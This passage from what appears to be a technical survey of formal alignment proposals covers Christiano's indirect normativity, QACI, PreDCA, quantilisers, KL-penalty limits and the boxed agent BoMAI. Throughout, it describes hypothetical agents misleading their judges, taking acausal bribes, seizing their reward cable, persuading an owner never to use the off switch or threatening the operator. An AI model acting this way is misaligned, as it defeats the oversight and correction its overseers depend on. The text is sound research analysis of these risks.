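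Wentworth's argument about values extrapolates from cases like information theory. People had vague ideas about information before Claude Shannon made them precise in 1948, so vague ideas about agency or human values may have precise forms too. This is a fair reason to look for them, but weak evidence that anyone will succeed, since mutual information describes a relation between two variables and values seem much more complicated.

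A correct definition can also be used in an unsafe goal. Suppose somebody finds the True Name of wise human judgement, and the designers tell the agent to maximise the score that wise judges would give its plan. This is Turner's grader-optimisation again, because the agent is aiming for a high evaluation, and a plan that would mislead even very wise judges can get the highest score.

The designers could instead ask the judges to write a utility function without seeing any plan, so that no plan can influence them. But the function then has to identify good outcomes in the agent's model of the world, which brings back the ontology problem. The formal proposals differ a good deal in which stage of the evaluation depends on the plan.

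### Christiano's hypothetical deliberation

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) defines a goal for an AI to pursue. To Christiano's knowledge, it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. The definition has four steps.

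1. Take detailed recordings of one person's brain. Define $H$ as the mathematical model of a brain that a brute-force search would find to explain those recordings.
2. Define $T$ as an idealised computer with unlimited time and memory. A formal specification of the programming language Python, with no limit on memory, would do.
3. Let $H$ use $T$ for as long as it takes. The simulated person can build a pleasant place to work, emulate colleagues and study ethics for centuries.
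4. Eventually the process outputs a number between 0 and 1. That number is the utility.

Nobody runs this process. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares its result to the number of primes below $2^{2^{100}}$, which is easy to define but hopeless to compute exactly. The agent would instead reason about the likely result, much as people can. For instance, it could work out that the process would probably disapprove of torture without simulating centuries of philosophy.

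The last step makes the utility a single number that mathematics fixes in advance, so AIXI's actions can't change it. Every plan would therefore have the same expected utility, and argmax could choose any of them. Christiano had in mind an agent with a different decision theory, which treats the output of any computation that predicts its choice as a consequence of that choice. The simulated people could then predict what the agent does and set the number accordingly. For AIXI, the process would have to output a utility function over histories instead of a number.

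Christiano's announcement of the proposal, *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, drew a long discussion of whether the agent could exploit that link. One commenter feared that it would steer the simulated people towards a definition that is easy to maximise. Another answered that the agent cannot influence a process that takes no input and never simulates the agent. That answer seems right, but it stops applying to Christiano's version once the simulated people study the agent. He wants them to do this when they know how to do it safely, because that is how they would control it. From then on they are judging what the agent does, and the objection about evaluations applies to them.

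The simulated people might also stop wanting what they wanted at the start. Christiano admits that if he found himself with an infinitely powerful computer, he would realise he was hypothetical and change his views on the moral importance of hypothetical people. A commenter adds that if people's real values are largely selfish, the simulated people may tell the agent to look after them instead of the people outside the simulation.

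The process may never output a number, because the simulated person could start a program that never stops. Christiano suggests stopping anything still running after, say, a million years. That would catch early accidents, but he wants the deliberation to eventually be able to run arbitrarily long computations, so no fixed limit can be permanent.

For an agent with limited computing power, the most damaging example is a commenter's, which uses a *cryptographic hash*. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice nobody can recover the file from it. Suppose the designers give the agent only a hash of the brain recordings, and the definition of $H$ begins with a brute-force search for the recordings that match it. The process, and so the utility, is mathematically the same as before. People who know whose brain it was can still say that the process would disapprove of torture.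 The agent can't work this out from the definition alone, because it can't break the hash. So even when people can reason about a definition, an agent may not be able to. Christiano replied that the agent could use people's models of one another, or ask them.

Another worry from the discussion is that such an agent might cause great damage while it is still learning its utility function. Collecting resources is useful for almost any goal, and at first the agent may know little more than that about its own goal.

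*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* also objects to the first step, because choosing what to model already involves ethical decisions. Hunger makes people less generous and less clear-headed, which is a reason to leave it out of the model, but knowing what it feels like may be part of why people care about others who suffer. Such choices could easily change the result of centuries of reflection. The blog post also argues that even if the reflection produces a function close to the right one, maximising it would still give very different results. That can happen, but only if an error in the function makes a bad plan score highest.

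Christiano later turned to a definition based on what people in the real world would say about their own future. He was no longer confident that an AI able to acquire power could also reason about the 2012 definition.

### QACI

Tamsin Leake's proposal, QACI (*question-answer counterfactual interval*), also relies on a person's reflection but doesn't use the brain recordings. The construction starts with a real event.

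1. A person receives a file on a computer, the question, and has a fixed time, say a day, to save another file, the answer. The question file is large and unusual enough that the same string of bits is unlikely to occur anywhere else by chance.
2. The formal definition takes all programs that might describe the universe, gives shorter ones more weight, and locates the two files in each.
3. For any other question $q$, it replaces the original question file with $q$ in that program, runs the program forward and reads whatever now appears in the place of the answer. Call the result $\text{QACI}(q)$.
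4. The first such question asks for a utility function. A day is too short to write one, so the person can reply with notes and a request to pass them on as the next question. Another simulated day then begins with those notes, and so on.
5. After enough days, an answer contains a finished utility function, which the agent maximises.

The files are strings of bits, which should be much easier to identify in a physical model than a person or a wish. The real interval also ends before the agent starts, so the agent can't bribe or threaten the person during it. If the questions never describe the agent's plans, no plan can mislead the person either.

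Each day in a long chain needs to be very reliable. If each day has a 1 per cent chance of spoiling the notes, a chain of 100 days has only about a 37 per cent chance of finishing without a fault, and a chain of 1,000 days has about a 4 in 100,000 chance. The simulated people could run several chains and compare them, but they would have to set this up through the same files.

The construction can also fail by locating the wrong thing, such as a backup copy of the question file. If the definition replaces the backup, the person still sees the original question, and the answer is the same whatever $q$ was. The definition has to exclude every such mistake in every program that carries much weight, and because it weights programs by length, it also has the problem of the malign prior. Leake published a mathematical version in 2023, but turning it into something an actual AI system could pursue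 is a separate, unsolved problem.

### Inferring values from behaviour

*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* argues that Christiano's proposal formalises handing the problem to simulated people and does not specify how to extrapolate anyone's values. It argues for first working out how a person makes decisions, then idealising that procedure by the procedure's own criteria. An agent like AIXI might seem well suited to the first step, since it could learn to predict a person's behaviour almost perfectly.

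Mindermann and Armstrong prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that predicting a person's behaviour perfectly isn't enough to infer what they want. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which expresses what the person wants, and a *planner* $p$, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The person's policy is then $\pi = p(R)$. An observer who knows $\pi$ exactly still has to split it into $R$ and $p$.

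Any reward function $R$ is compatible with any policy $\pi$, because there is a planner that ignores its input and always produces $\pi$. If the owner waters his plant every day until the roots rot, he may want a healthy plant and be bad at gardening, or he may be killing it on purpose. Watching him in more situations doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what he would do in every situation.

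An agent cannot find a safe compromise either. Mindermann and Armstrong show this with an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and others. A policy's *regret* is how much less it earns than the best policy. Suppose the possible totals under $R$ run from 0 to 100, and the agent's policy earns 30. If people want $R$, its regret is 70. If they want the opposite, $-R$, the best possible total is 0 and the policy earns −30, so its regret is 30. The two regrets add up to 100 for any policy, so at least one is 50 or more. Whatever the agent does, its regret is at least half the worst possible under some reward function that fits the evidence.

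The natural remedy is to apply Occam's razor and prefer the pair $(p, R)$ with the shortest description. Mindermann and Armstrong show that this favours absurd pairs. The following three pairs all produce the right behaviour.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Always produces $\pi$, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what $\pi$ does, 0 otherwise | Wants to do exactly what he does, so never makes a mistake |
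| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what $\pi$ does, 0 otherwise | Always does what he least wants |

Suppose the shortest description of $\pi$ has 1,000 bits. A short program, say 20 bits long, can turn any pair that fits into $\pi$ by applying the planner to the reward, so no such pair can be much shorter than 980 bits. Another short program can build each pair in the table from $\pi$, so each needs only about 1,020 bits. A realistic account of the person's wants and biases also has to say which parts of his behaviour are mistakes. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that this takes more bits, so applying the razor will tend to rule it out. Even if somebody found the realistic pair, reversing the reward and making the planner reverse it back would give a pair of about the same length that fits equally well but has the opposite values.

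As with AIXI's prior, these lengths depend on the programming language, and in a contrived language the realistic pair could be the shortest. The result holds only for languages that can express simple operations, such as reversing a sign, in few bits. Even where it holds, people's values may still be knowable. People regularly judge one another's mistakes and often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which behaviour alone can't supply and designers would have to build in.

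### Kosoy's proposals

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, builds in such an assumption. In PreDCA, a proposal from 2022, the agent looks through its physical model of the world for *precursors*, agents whose choices determined whether the AI would run at all. It then works out which of these is its user, infers the user's utility function and helps to maximise it. (The name is short for precursor detection, classification and assistance.)

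The inference rests on a measure of how good an agent is at pursuing a given goal. Leaving out the details of how the agent models the world, a candidate utility function $U$ gets a weight proportional to

$$\frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr(\text{a random policy does at least as well by } U \text{ as the user does})},$$

where $K(U)$ is the length of its shortest description and shorter policies are more likely to be drawn. A goal gets a high weight if it is simple and few random policies would serve it as well as the user's behaviour does.

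The rule gives a sensible answer when applied to an owner who waters his plant whenever the soil is dry. The lengths and probabilities below are invented.

| Candidate goal | Length in bits | Chance that a random policy does as well | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A healthy plant | 40 | 2<sup>−60</sup> | 2<sup>20</sup> |
| Nothing at all | 5 | 1 | 2<sup>−5</sup> |
| Doing exactly what the owner does | 1,005 | 2<sup>−1000</sup> | 2<sup>−5</sup> |
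| A dead plant | 41 | about 1 | about 2<sup>−41</sup> |

The best explanation outweighs the absurd ones by a factor of more than 30 million. Kosoy's rule avoids the theorem by assuming that people are fairly good at getting what they want, but behaviour can't confirm this, and the inference fails when it's false. Suppose the owner waters every day and the roots rot. Perhaps half of all random policies would be as good for the plant, so the weight of "a healthy plant" drops to 2<sup>−39</sup>. "Wet soil", with a length of 40 bits, could now have a weight of 2<sup>20</sup>. An agent that acted on this would keep the soil as wet as possible. Kosoy's fuller theory can attribute some mistakes to the user's false beliefs, such as a belief that the plant needs daily watering, but the agent has to infer these beliefs from the same behaviour.

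People may not have a utility function to find. Someone's preferences can change over time, depend on the options in front of him or conflict with each other, as the preferences of committee members do. Kosoy's rule will still select one in such cases, and there is no obvious way to test its choice. The designers can check a prediction that the owner will water tomorrow, but opposite accounts of what he wants make the same prediction.

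PreDCA must also pick out the right precursor. A programmer's parents helped determine whether the AI would exist, and in some hypotheses so did whoever is simulating the programmer. The classification step has to exclude all of them. The proposal rests on a theory of agents inside their own world that Kosoy is still developing, and nobody has shown that PreDCA's top-ranked plans would be acceptable.

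### The Universal Alignment Test

A stranger candidate goal makes no reference to human values. The researcher known as plex had the idea and a small working group developed it, according to Green, Gurkenglas and colleagues in *A robust pointer to human values*. They imagine civilisations that have not solved the alignment problem but have enough computing power to simulate a world like ours. Such a civilisation might run simulations to see how different AI designs treat their creators, then give control of its own universe to a design that treated them well.

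The proposed agent's only goal is for an agent with goals like its own to control the universe one level up. If it is in one of these simulations, it can achieve that by passing the test. Guessing what the simulators want and doing that would be a mistake, because they would conclude that a copy of the agent in their world would ignore them and try to please whoever was simulating them. The agent does best by serving its apparent creators, which in our world means us.

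The agent will act on the possibility that it is in a simulation even if it thinks this unlikely. Its utility function gives every plan the same score in worlds with no higher level, so those worlds don't affect its choice. Suppose it assigns a probability of one in a million to being in a test, and one plan has a 30 per cent chance of passing while another has 20 per cent. The first plan is better by one part in ten million, so a maximiser will choose it.

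Green and colleagues think this goal may resist Goodhart's law because the real judges are outside the universe. The agent can never observe them, so it stays uncertain about their standard and has less reason to push any part of the world to an extreme. That argument doesn't hold for AIXI. An agent that is unsure which of many judges it faces maximises the probability-weighted average of their verdicts, and that average is one fixed function of the plan, which an exhaustive search can exploit like any other.

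The first version failed because of *acausal bribery*. The agent's only goal in that version was for somebody to run it one level up. A hostile superintelligence could commit to running the agent if and only if the agent turns its own world into paperclips. It wouldn't have to send a message, because an agent that reasons about possible simulators would predict the offer. Suppose the benevolent testers have a combined weight of 1. If hostile simulators have a combined weight of 50 but all want different things, and no single bribe has a weight above 0.9, serving people is still the best plan. But if a group with a weight of 1.1 wants the same thing, accepting its bribe becomes the better plan. Green and colleagues expect hostile simulators to vastly outnumber benevolent ones.

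Their fix is to make the agent want full control of a universe at least as large as ours appears to be, so that a briber would have to give up its own universe to gain ours. They aren't sure this is enough, because it depends on how a briber weighs that loss against what it could gain in all the worlds where people aren't in a simulation.

Kosoy pointed out that if the design really does serve its creators, the briber loses nothing by handing over the bribe. A superintelligence that wants paperclips could build the agent and give it control of its universe, and the agent would make paperclips for it. Green and colleagues answer that an agent that has just taken a bribe is willing to betray its creators for simulators, so the briber should expect it to betray the briber too, for a simulator one level up. This is a decent reply, but it assumes the briber would think similar bribes likely one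 level up, which nobody has shown.

The proposal also needs formal definitions of "one level up", of control over resources and of a universe larger than ours appears to be, and none exists yet. Green and colleagues were still trying to fix the bribery problem when they decided to merge their project with QACI, which they thought was easier to implement and "somewhat less doomy". They quote plex telling the group that "there are so many ways this could go wrong".

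### A goal of accepting correction

Making an agent *corrigible*, so that it lets people correct it or switch it off, is a less ambitious goal than capturing what people value. In 2025 the computer scientist Aran Nayebi proposed a utility function for this and proved theorems about it. Its five parts, from most to least heavily weighted, are deferring to people, keeping the off switch within their reach, telling the truth, limiting side effects and doing the assigned task. The weights differ so much that a gain in a later part can't make up for a real loss in an earlier one.

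A simplified version with two parts shows how the weights work. Let $D$ be 1 if the agent never interferes with correction and 0 if it does, let $T$ be its success at the task, between 0 and 1, and let

$$U = W D + T.$$

Suppose some policy never interferes and so scores at least $W$. A policy that interferes with probability $q$ scores at most $W(1-q) + 1$, so it can be the best policy only if $q \le 1/W$. With $W = 1{,}000$, the agent's own estimate of the probability that it interferes is at most 0.001, whatever the task and however many policies it compares.

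This guarantee holds over all plans and doesn't require a perfect account of human values, but it depends on what $D$ records. If $D$ only records whether the agent blocked the switch, the agent may persuade its owner never to press it. Nayebi's parts for truthfulness and side effects address such cases, but each needs a definition that still works when the agent searches over all plans.

Nayebi's theorems first cover a single round, in which the agent may know things that the person at the switch doesn't, then extend to many rounds and to agents that create other agents. The many-round result bounds the chance of a safety violation if the agent learns each part with a small average error and plans almost optimally. But an error that is small on average over one set of histories can still be large on the history that a maximiser steers towards. A squared error that averages one in a million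 can be zero everywhere except on one history in a million, where it is 1. For an agent like AIXI, the error has to stay small on the histories produced by the policy it chooses.

Corrigibility also relies on the people in charge to judge whether the plan is good, so it won't stop the device if they never notice the rotting roots.

### What checking a candidate would require

The utility function $U$ is safe to maximise if every unacceptable plan scores below some acceptable one. A designer could check this by finding one acceptable plan and its score $s$, then proving that every unacceptable plan scores below $s$. The proof would have to cover every plan that anyone would object to.

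Testing can't rule out a bad policy that scores above $s$. If a team tries a trillion random policies for the balcony device and finds no such policy, they can be 95 per cent confident that such policies make up less than about three in a trillion. But there are 2<sup>32,766</sup> policies in all, so the number of bad ones scoring above $s$ could still have more than 9,800 digits, and a single one is enough for argmax to go wrong.

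So the team needs a proof, and some researchers doubt that one is possible. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, bases his case partly on Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. He concludes that no algorithm can verify that a fully general AI system is safe. Nayebi similarly finds that no algorithm can decide whether an agent will ever stop being corrigible after an attacker has altered it in an arbitrary way, though the question is decidable over a fixed, finite horizon.

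These theorems concern a checker that must handle any program. Designers can choose a candidate that is easy to reason about. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program sorts lists correctly, yet programmers have proved that particular sorting programs do. Similarly, a proof of a few lines shows that $U_p$ is safe for AIXI, even though AIXI isn't computable. Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion is therefore too strong if it means that nobody could prove a particular utility function safe.

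The harder obstacle is that a proof needs a formal statement of which plans are acceptable. The statement may exclude some good plans, as $U_p$ does, but it must exclude every bad one. The factoring problem has a simple test that does this, but nobody has a comparable test for running a hospital. A team that had such a test could use it to score plans directly, and would have little need for CEV or a simulated philosopher.

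The proof has to cover the agent's prior as well as $U$. In the indirect proposals, the designers can't inspect the final utility function, because nobody can run Christiano's deliberation or a thousand simulated days of QACI. Any proof about the result would have to follow from how the designers set up the process, including whom they chose, what that person could see and when the process stops.

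## Making the search or the agent's reach smaller

If nobody can prove a utility function safe to maximise over all plans, designers can keep the imperfect function and change the agent instead. They can make the agent search less thoroughly, or let it keep maximising but give it very little power over the outside world. Researchers have proved results about both kinds of design, but each proof depends on the designers getting something else right.

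### Quantilisers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a *quantiliser*. It starts from a trusted probability distribution $\gamma$ over actions, such as those a person might take. Each action can be a whole plan. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$ of the probability, keeping their relative weights. With $q = 1$ it imitates the trusted distribution, and as $q$ approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser over the actions to which $\gamma$ gives nonzero probability.

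Each action in the top fraction gets probability $\gamma(a)/q$, apart from one at the boundary, which may get less, and all other actions get 0. So if $Q$ is the quantiliser's distribution, $Q(a) \le \gamma(a)/q$ for every action. Let $c(a) \ge 0$ be any harm that the utility function leaves out. Then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a).$$

The expected harm is at most $1/q$ times what the trusted distribution would cause, and the designers don't need to know what $c$ is.

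Suppose $\gamma$ describes how people look after a neighbour's plant, and one person in ten thousand would pull it up and cover the pot with film. If that counts as a harm of 1 and everything else as 0, the baseline harm is 0.0001. With $q = 0.01$, the expected harm is at most 0.0001/0.01 = 0.01, so the device pulls up the plant at most one time in a hundred. A maximiser whose utility function ranked that trick first would do it every time. With $q = 0.0001$, the bound rises to 1 and no longer limits how often the device pulls up the plant.

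According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarises Taylor's work, no other strategy with the same limit on expected harm achieves higher expected utility. An agent that gave some action a probability above $\gamma(a)/q$ would break the limit if all the harm came from that action. The best an agent can do is therefore to give the highest-scoring actions as much probability as this cap allows.

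The cap applies to good actions too. If a person would write down a cure for some disease with probability $10^{-12}$, a 0.01-quantiliser does so with probability at most $10^{-10}$. One critic argued that a quantiliser is about as capable as a perfect optimiser whose strategy has to fit into $\log_2(1/q)$ bits, which is under 7 bits for $q = 0.01$.

For moderate $q$, a quantiliser is easy to approximate by drawing 100 actions from $\gamma$ and taking the best. An action can be chosen only if it is drawn, which happens with probability at most $100\,\gamma(a)$, so the same bound holds. Training a system to behave like a quantiliser without all that sampling is harder. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, a proponent of risk-averse AIs calls this an open problem.

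### Where the bound stops helping

Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee. If the device quantilises each morning separately with $q = 0.01$, two mornings can multiply the harm by 10,000 and three by a million. Suppose a trading program buys or sells one share every minute, and the trusted distribution is a fair coin. Another computer records each choice as a 0 or a 1 and, after a million minutes, runs the resulting file as a program. No single choice is more than twice as likely as under the coin, yet together the choices could produce a dangerous program. Quantilising over the whole sequence restores the bound, but then the agent can improve each decision only slightly.

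The bound also assumes that the utility function leaves out only harms. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, allows for benefits it leaves out as well. Suppose the unscored effects of an action are never better than $+c$, and under the trusted distribution they average at least $-k$. Then a quantiliser's unscored effects can average as low as

$$-\frac{k}{q} - \frac{(1-q)\,c}{q}.$$

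With $q = 0.01$ and $k = 0.0001$, this is −0.01 if there are no unscored benefits and −1 if unscored benefits can be as large as 0.01. Ordinary actions may do large amounts of unnoticed good and harm that roughly cancel out, and a quantiliser can keep the harm and lose the good. Carey proves that if the unscored benefits have no upper limit, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

In his experiments on three simple control tasks and games, quantilisers did better by the true standard than agents trained to maximise a flawed reward, but they rarely beat plain imitation. Only the strictest quantiliser ($q = 0.01$) clearly beat it, in a task where a one-legged robot has to hop forwards and the flawed reward measures how far it leans. In video pinball, the only task covered by a theoretical guarantee, quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation.

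Turner asks where the trusted distribution and the threshold would come from. If $\gamma$ gives all plans equal weight, he doubts that any threshold would select mostly plans that make lots of diamonds. If one random plan in $10^{12}$ makes any, $q$ has to be about $10^{-12}$ to pick such plans regularly, and the bound then allows a trillion times the baseline harm. He also objects to simply accepting any plan above a high score, because many such plans might involve building a dangerous superintelligence. A quantiliser guards against this better than a bare threshold does, but only because $\gamma$ can be based on what people do, and people seldom choose to build one.

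### Matching the search to the quality of the goal

Jeremy Gillen, another alignment researcher, doubts that designers can avoid using graders, because he thinks any useful agent must internally do something equivalent to optimising against one. He argues for *soft optimisation*, in which designers derive the strength of the search from theory instead of choosing it by hand.

The quantiliser's bound shows how this can work. Suppose the utility function's error, ignoring its sign, averages at most $\varepsilon$ over the trusted distribution. It then averages at most $\varepsilon/q$ over the quantiliser's choices, so the intended value $V$ satisfies

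$$E_Q[V] \;\ge\; E_Q[U] - \frac{\varepsilon}{q}.$$

If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 under $\gamma$, the top fraction $q$ averages $100 - 50q$. The table uses $\varepsilon = 0.5$.

| $q$ | Average score | Largest possible average error | Guaranteed intended value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 5 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 50 | 49.5 |
| 0.001 | 99.95 | 500 | None |

The best choice here is $q = 0.1$. With a utility function a hundred times more accurate, the best choice would be $q = 0.01$, and the guarantee would rise to 99. So a crude utility function can be good enough if the search is correspondingly weak.

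Measuring $\varepsilon$ is the difficult part, because a limited test will probably miss the rare, very large errors that heavy tails produce. Gillen also accepts that his method still favours overrated policies a little. A developer who wants better results can always lower $q$, though Gillen hopes that a value derived from theory will be less tempting to change than one somebody picked.

### Staying close to a model of people

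Developers of language models usually apply a softer restraint, the penalty on KL divergence from an original model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the standard derivation of the best policy under this penalty:

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\lambda},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model, $R$ is the reward and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Unlike a quantiliser, this policy has no fixed cap. Suppose one output has a probability of 0.0001 under the original model and a reward of 1, while every other output has a reward of 0. With $\lambda = 0.2$, its probability rises to about 1.5 per cent. With $\lambda = 0.1$ it rises to 69 per cent.

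A small enough divergence still keeps very unlikely outputs unlikely. But the original model only imitates people, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that staying close to the imitator may not keep an agent close to the people it imitates. Training pushes the imitator to give a reasonable probability to what people do, but it can't get it to rule out everything they would never do. If the owner would never pull up the plant but the imitator gives this a one-in-a-million chance, an agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it and infinite divergence from the owner.

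Their main theorem is about an imitator that predicts human actions with the universal prior, which AIXI uses to predict percepts. Suppose the device has such a model of its owner, and hail has never fallen.

1. Take any program that predicts the owner's behaviour well. Change it so that it predicts the same behaviour until the first hailstorm, and from then on predicts a policy that nearly maximises $U$.
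2. The changed program is longer by some number of bits, $\Delta$. These describe hail, the utility function, a search routine and one number that the search needs.
3. Until it hails, both programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data can separate them. The changed program keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the original's weight.
4. When it hails, the imitator therefore gives a probability of at least $2^{-\Delta}$ to the owner becoming a maximiser. A device that does this itself diverges from the imitator by at most $\Delta$ bits over the rest of its life.

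If $\Delta$ is 50 bits (about 34.7 nats), a lifetime limit of 35 nats permits almost full maximisation, however long the device runs and however sensibly its owner has always behaved. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

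A quantiliser does better here if it quantilises over whole plans. With $q = 0.01$ and the same imitator, it makes the 50-bit switch with probability at most $100 \times 2^{-50}$, or about one in ten trillion. Its divergence from the imitator is at most 6.6 bits, but an agent limited only to that average divergence could make the switch about 14 per cent of the time and otherwise behave normally.

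Cohen and his co-authors also tested the idea on a language model, Mixtral. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation and received a reward for how positive the student's replies sounded, as judged by another model. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. When divergence was limited to 20 nats for the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, and it kept earning 0.5 because the student said nothing back. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, after which staying silent added very little. A limit of 10 nats produced a milder version of this behaviour. That limit would allow a behaviour found in one conversation in 22,000 to become certain, but Cohen and his co-authors doubt that teachers behave like this even that often in the collected conversations. Another language model compared transcripts and judged the original model's teaching better than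 the 20-nat agent's 89 per cent of the time.

This is decent evidence that a small divergence can be enough for a lasting switch to some simple behaviour. It isn't evidence that the behaviour with the highest reward is usually simple, which the theorem also requires, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this. Their proof also concerns an ideal predictor that nobody can build.

One suggested fix is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person it imitates assigns to that action.

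| Action | First model | Second model | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Wait | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Pull up the plant | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.9, and the imitator asks the owner what to do with the remaining probability of 0.1. As long as the true model is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the owner does, so an agent close to the imitator is at least as close to the owner. The probability of asking shrinks over time, because the sum of its cubes over all time is finite. Nobody knows how to approximate such an imitator faithfully. Several trained models might stand in for the plausible set, but Cohen and his co-authors are reluctant to rely on that where a catastrophe is possible.

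### Assuming the worst about the world

Cohen and Hutter had earlier applied the same caution to an agent's beliefs about the world in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, as AIXI does. It then takes world models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds $\beta$, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case value among them.

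Suppose the balcony device has three world models left and is comparing its usual watering with a new fertiliser.

| World model | Probability | Usual watering | New fertiliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

On average the fertiliser is worth 0.79 and the usual watering 0.76, so AIXI would choose the fertiliser. With $\beta = 0.85$, the agent considers the first two models and chooses the usual watering, because its worst case is 0.7 and the fertiliser's is 0.6. With $\beta = 0.5$, the agent considers only the first model and chooses the fertiliser.

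An agent this cautious would learn little by itself, so it can hand any decision to a mentor. At each step it draws one model of the world and one of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and uses them to calculate how much reward the mentor would get. It defers to the mentor if this amount exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is 0. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of deferring goes to 0.

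Their safety theorem concerns an event $E$ that has never happened, such as the device seizing its reward cable. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)},$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the weight the agent initially gives to the true world. The proof uses a twin of that world which behaves identically until $E$ happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. Its initial weight is $c_E$ times the true world's, and until $E$ happens no evidence can change this ratio. If $\beta$ is high enough, the twin is always among the models considered, so every plan that leads directly to $E$ has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then picks something else or asks the mentor. The dogmatic prior uses a similar hell, but there the designers have to decide in advance what it punishes. Here the agent's models already include a twin for every event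 that is easy enough to compute, including events nobody has thought to describe.

The theorem also covers agents with bad priors, provided the prior gives the true world some weight. A malign program may make the agent avoid good plans, but it can't remove the twin from the set. But the agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. If the true world has a weight of 0.5 and the twin is 20 bits more complicated, a 99 per cent guarantee requires $1 - \beta$ to be about five in a billion. If the true world started with a small weight, $\beta$ would have to be much closer to 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest starting with a long period in which the mentor makes every decision, so that this weight has time to grow.

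The agent is intractable except with very simple sets of models, and the theorem doesn't cover events that the mentor causes or that have already happened. "Unprecedented" is also a poor substitute for "bad", since the first cure for a disease is unprecedented. Still, the agent does more than imitate the mentor. If choosing heads earns a reward of 1, choosing tails earns 1/2, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

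### A maximiser in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), an agent that still maximises fully but is limited in what it can achieve. Its computer sits in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. The episode ends when the operator opens the door to leave, and BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise reward within that episode.

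AIXI could gain from seizing its reward cable because it still had many evenings of reward ahead. BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, once he has left the room, and by then it has received every reward it is trying to maximise. Power outside the room therefore can't increase its reward, even if BoMAI knows exactly how to get that power.

That reasoning assumes that BoMAI understands its own situation. Suppose that in one of its world models the reward is the number the operator types, and in another it is the number in the building's log after he has gone home. The two models predict the same rewards as long as nobody alters the log, but if BoMAI believed the second, it would have a reason to get the operator to alter the log. Cohen and colleagues call a model *benign* if, roughly, the rewards of an episode don't depend on what that episode's actions cause outside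 the room.

BoMAI uses a prior that penalises programs for the memory they need. The theorem is that, as this penalty becomes more severe, the probability approaches 1 that from some episode onwards BoMAI always plans with a benign model. BoMAI's most probable model eventually predicts accurately, and under a severe penalty it probably ends up using no more memory than a perfectly accurate model. The proof assumes that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than that.

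The whole result depends on this *Space Requirements Assumption*. The assumption is plausible, since a model that tracks the building's log has to represent more than the room. The memory penalty should also count heavily against Christiano's civilisations inside short programs, because running a universe takes far more memory than writing down its laws. But nobody has proved the assumption, and the evidence for it is indirect. Among programs that scored above the median on a public set of simulated tasks, those for larger environments used more memory.

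BoMAI also needs a human mentor, who takes over for whole episodes when BoMAI expects to learn a lot from them. In the limit, BoMAI earns at least as much reward as the mentor, and the mentor takes over less and less often. Like AIXI, it is intractable. The safety theorem also doesn't guarantee safety in any particular episode. Cohen and his co-authors argue informally that BoMAI would learn early on that an open door means no more reward, well before it knew enough about the outside world to plan for it.

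Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter are more worried that BoMAI might threaten the operator with a disaster outside the room unless he gives it high rewards. They reply that it can affect the outside world only through him, so he can defeat the threat by doing nothing when he leaves. That works if he recognises the threat and doesn't give in to fear.

Even if BoMAI is unambitious, its reward is not safe to maximise, because two pieces of advice that please the operator equally get the same score, whatever happens when he follows them. If he asks how to look after his plant, he has to reward the answer before he can go out to the balcony and try it. BoMAI would recommend watering every day if he found that answer the most convincing.

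## Why researchers disagree about practical relevance

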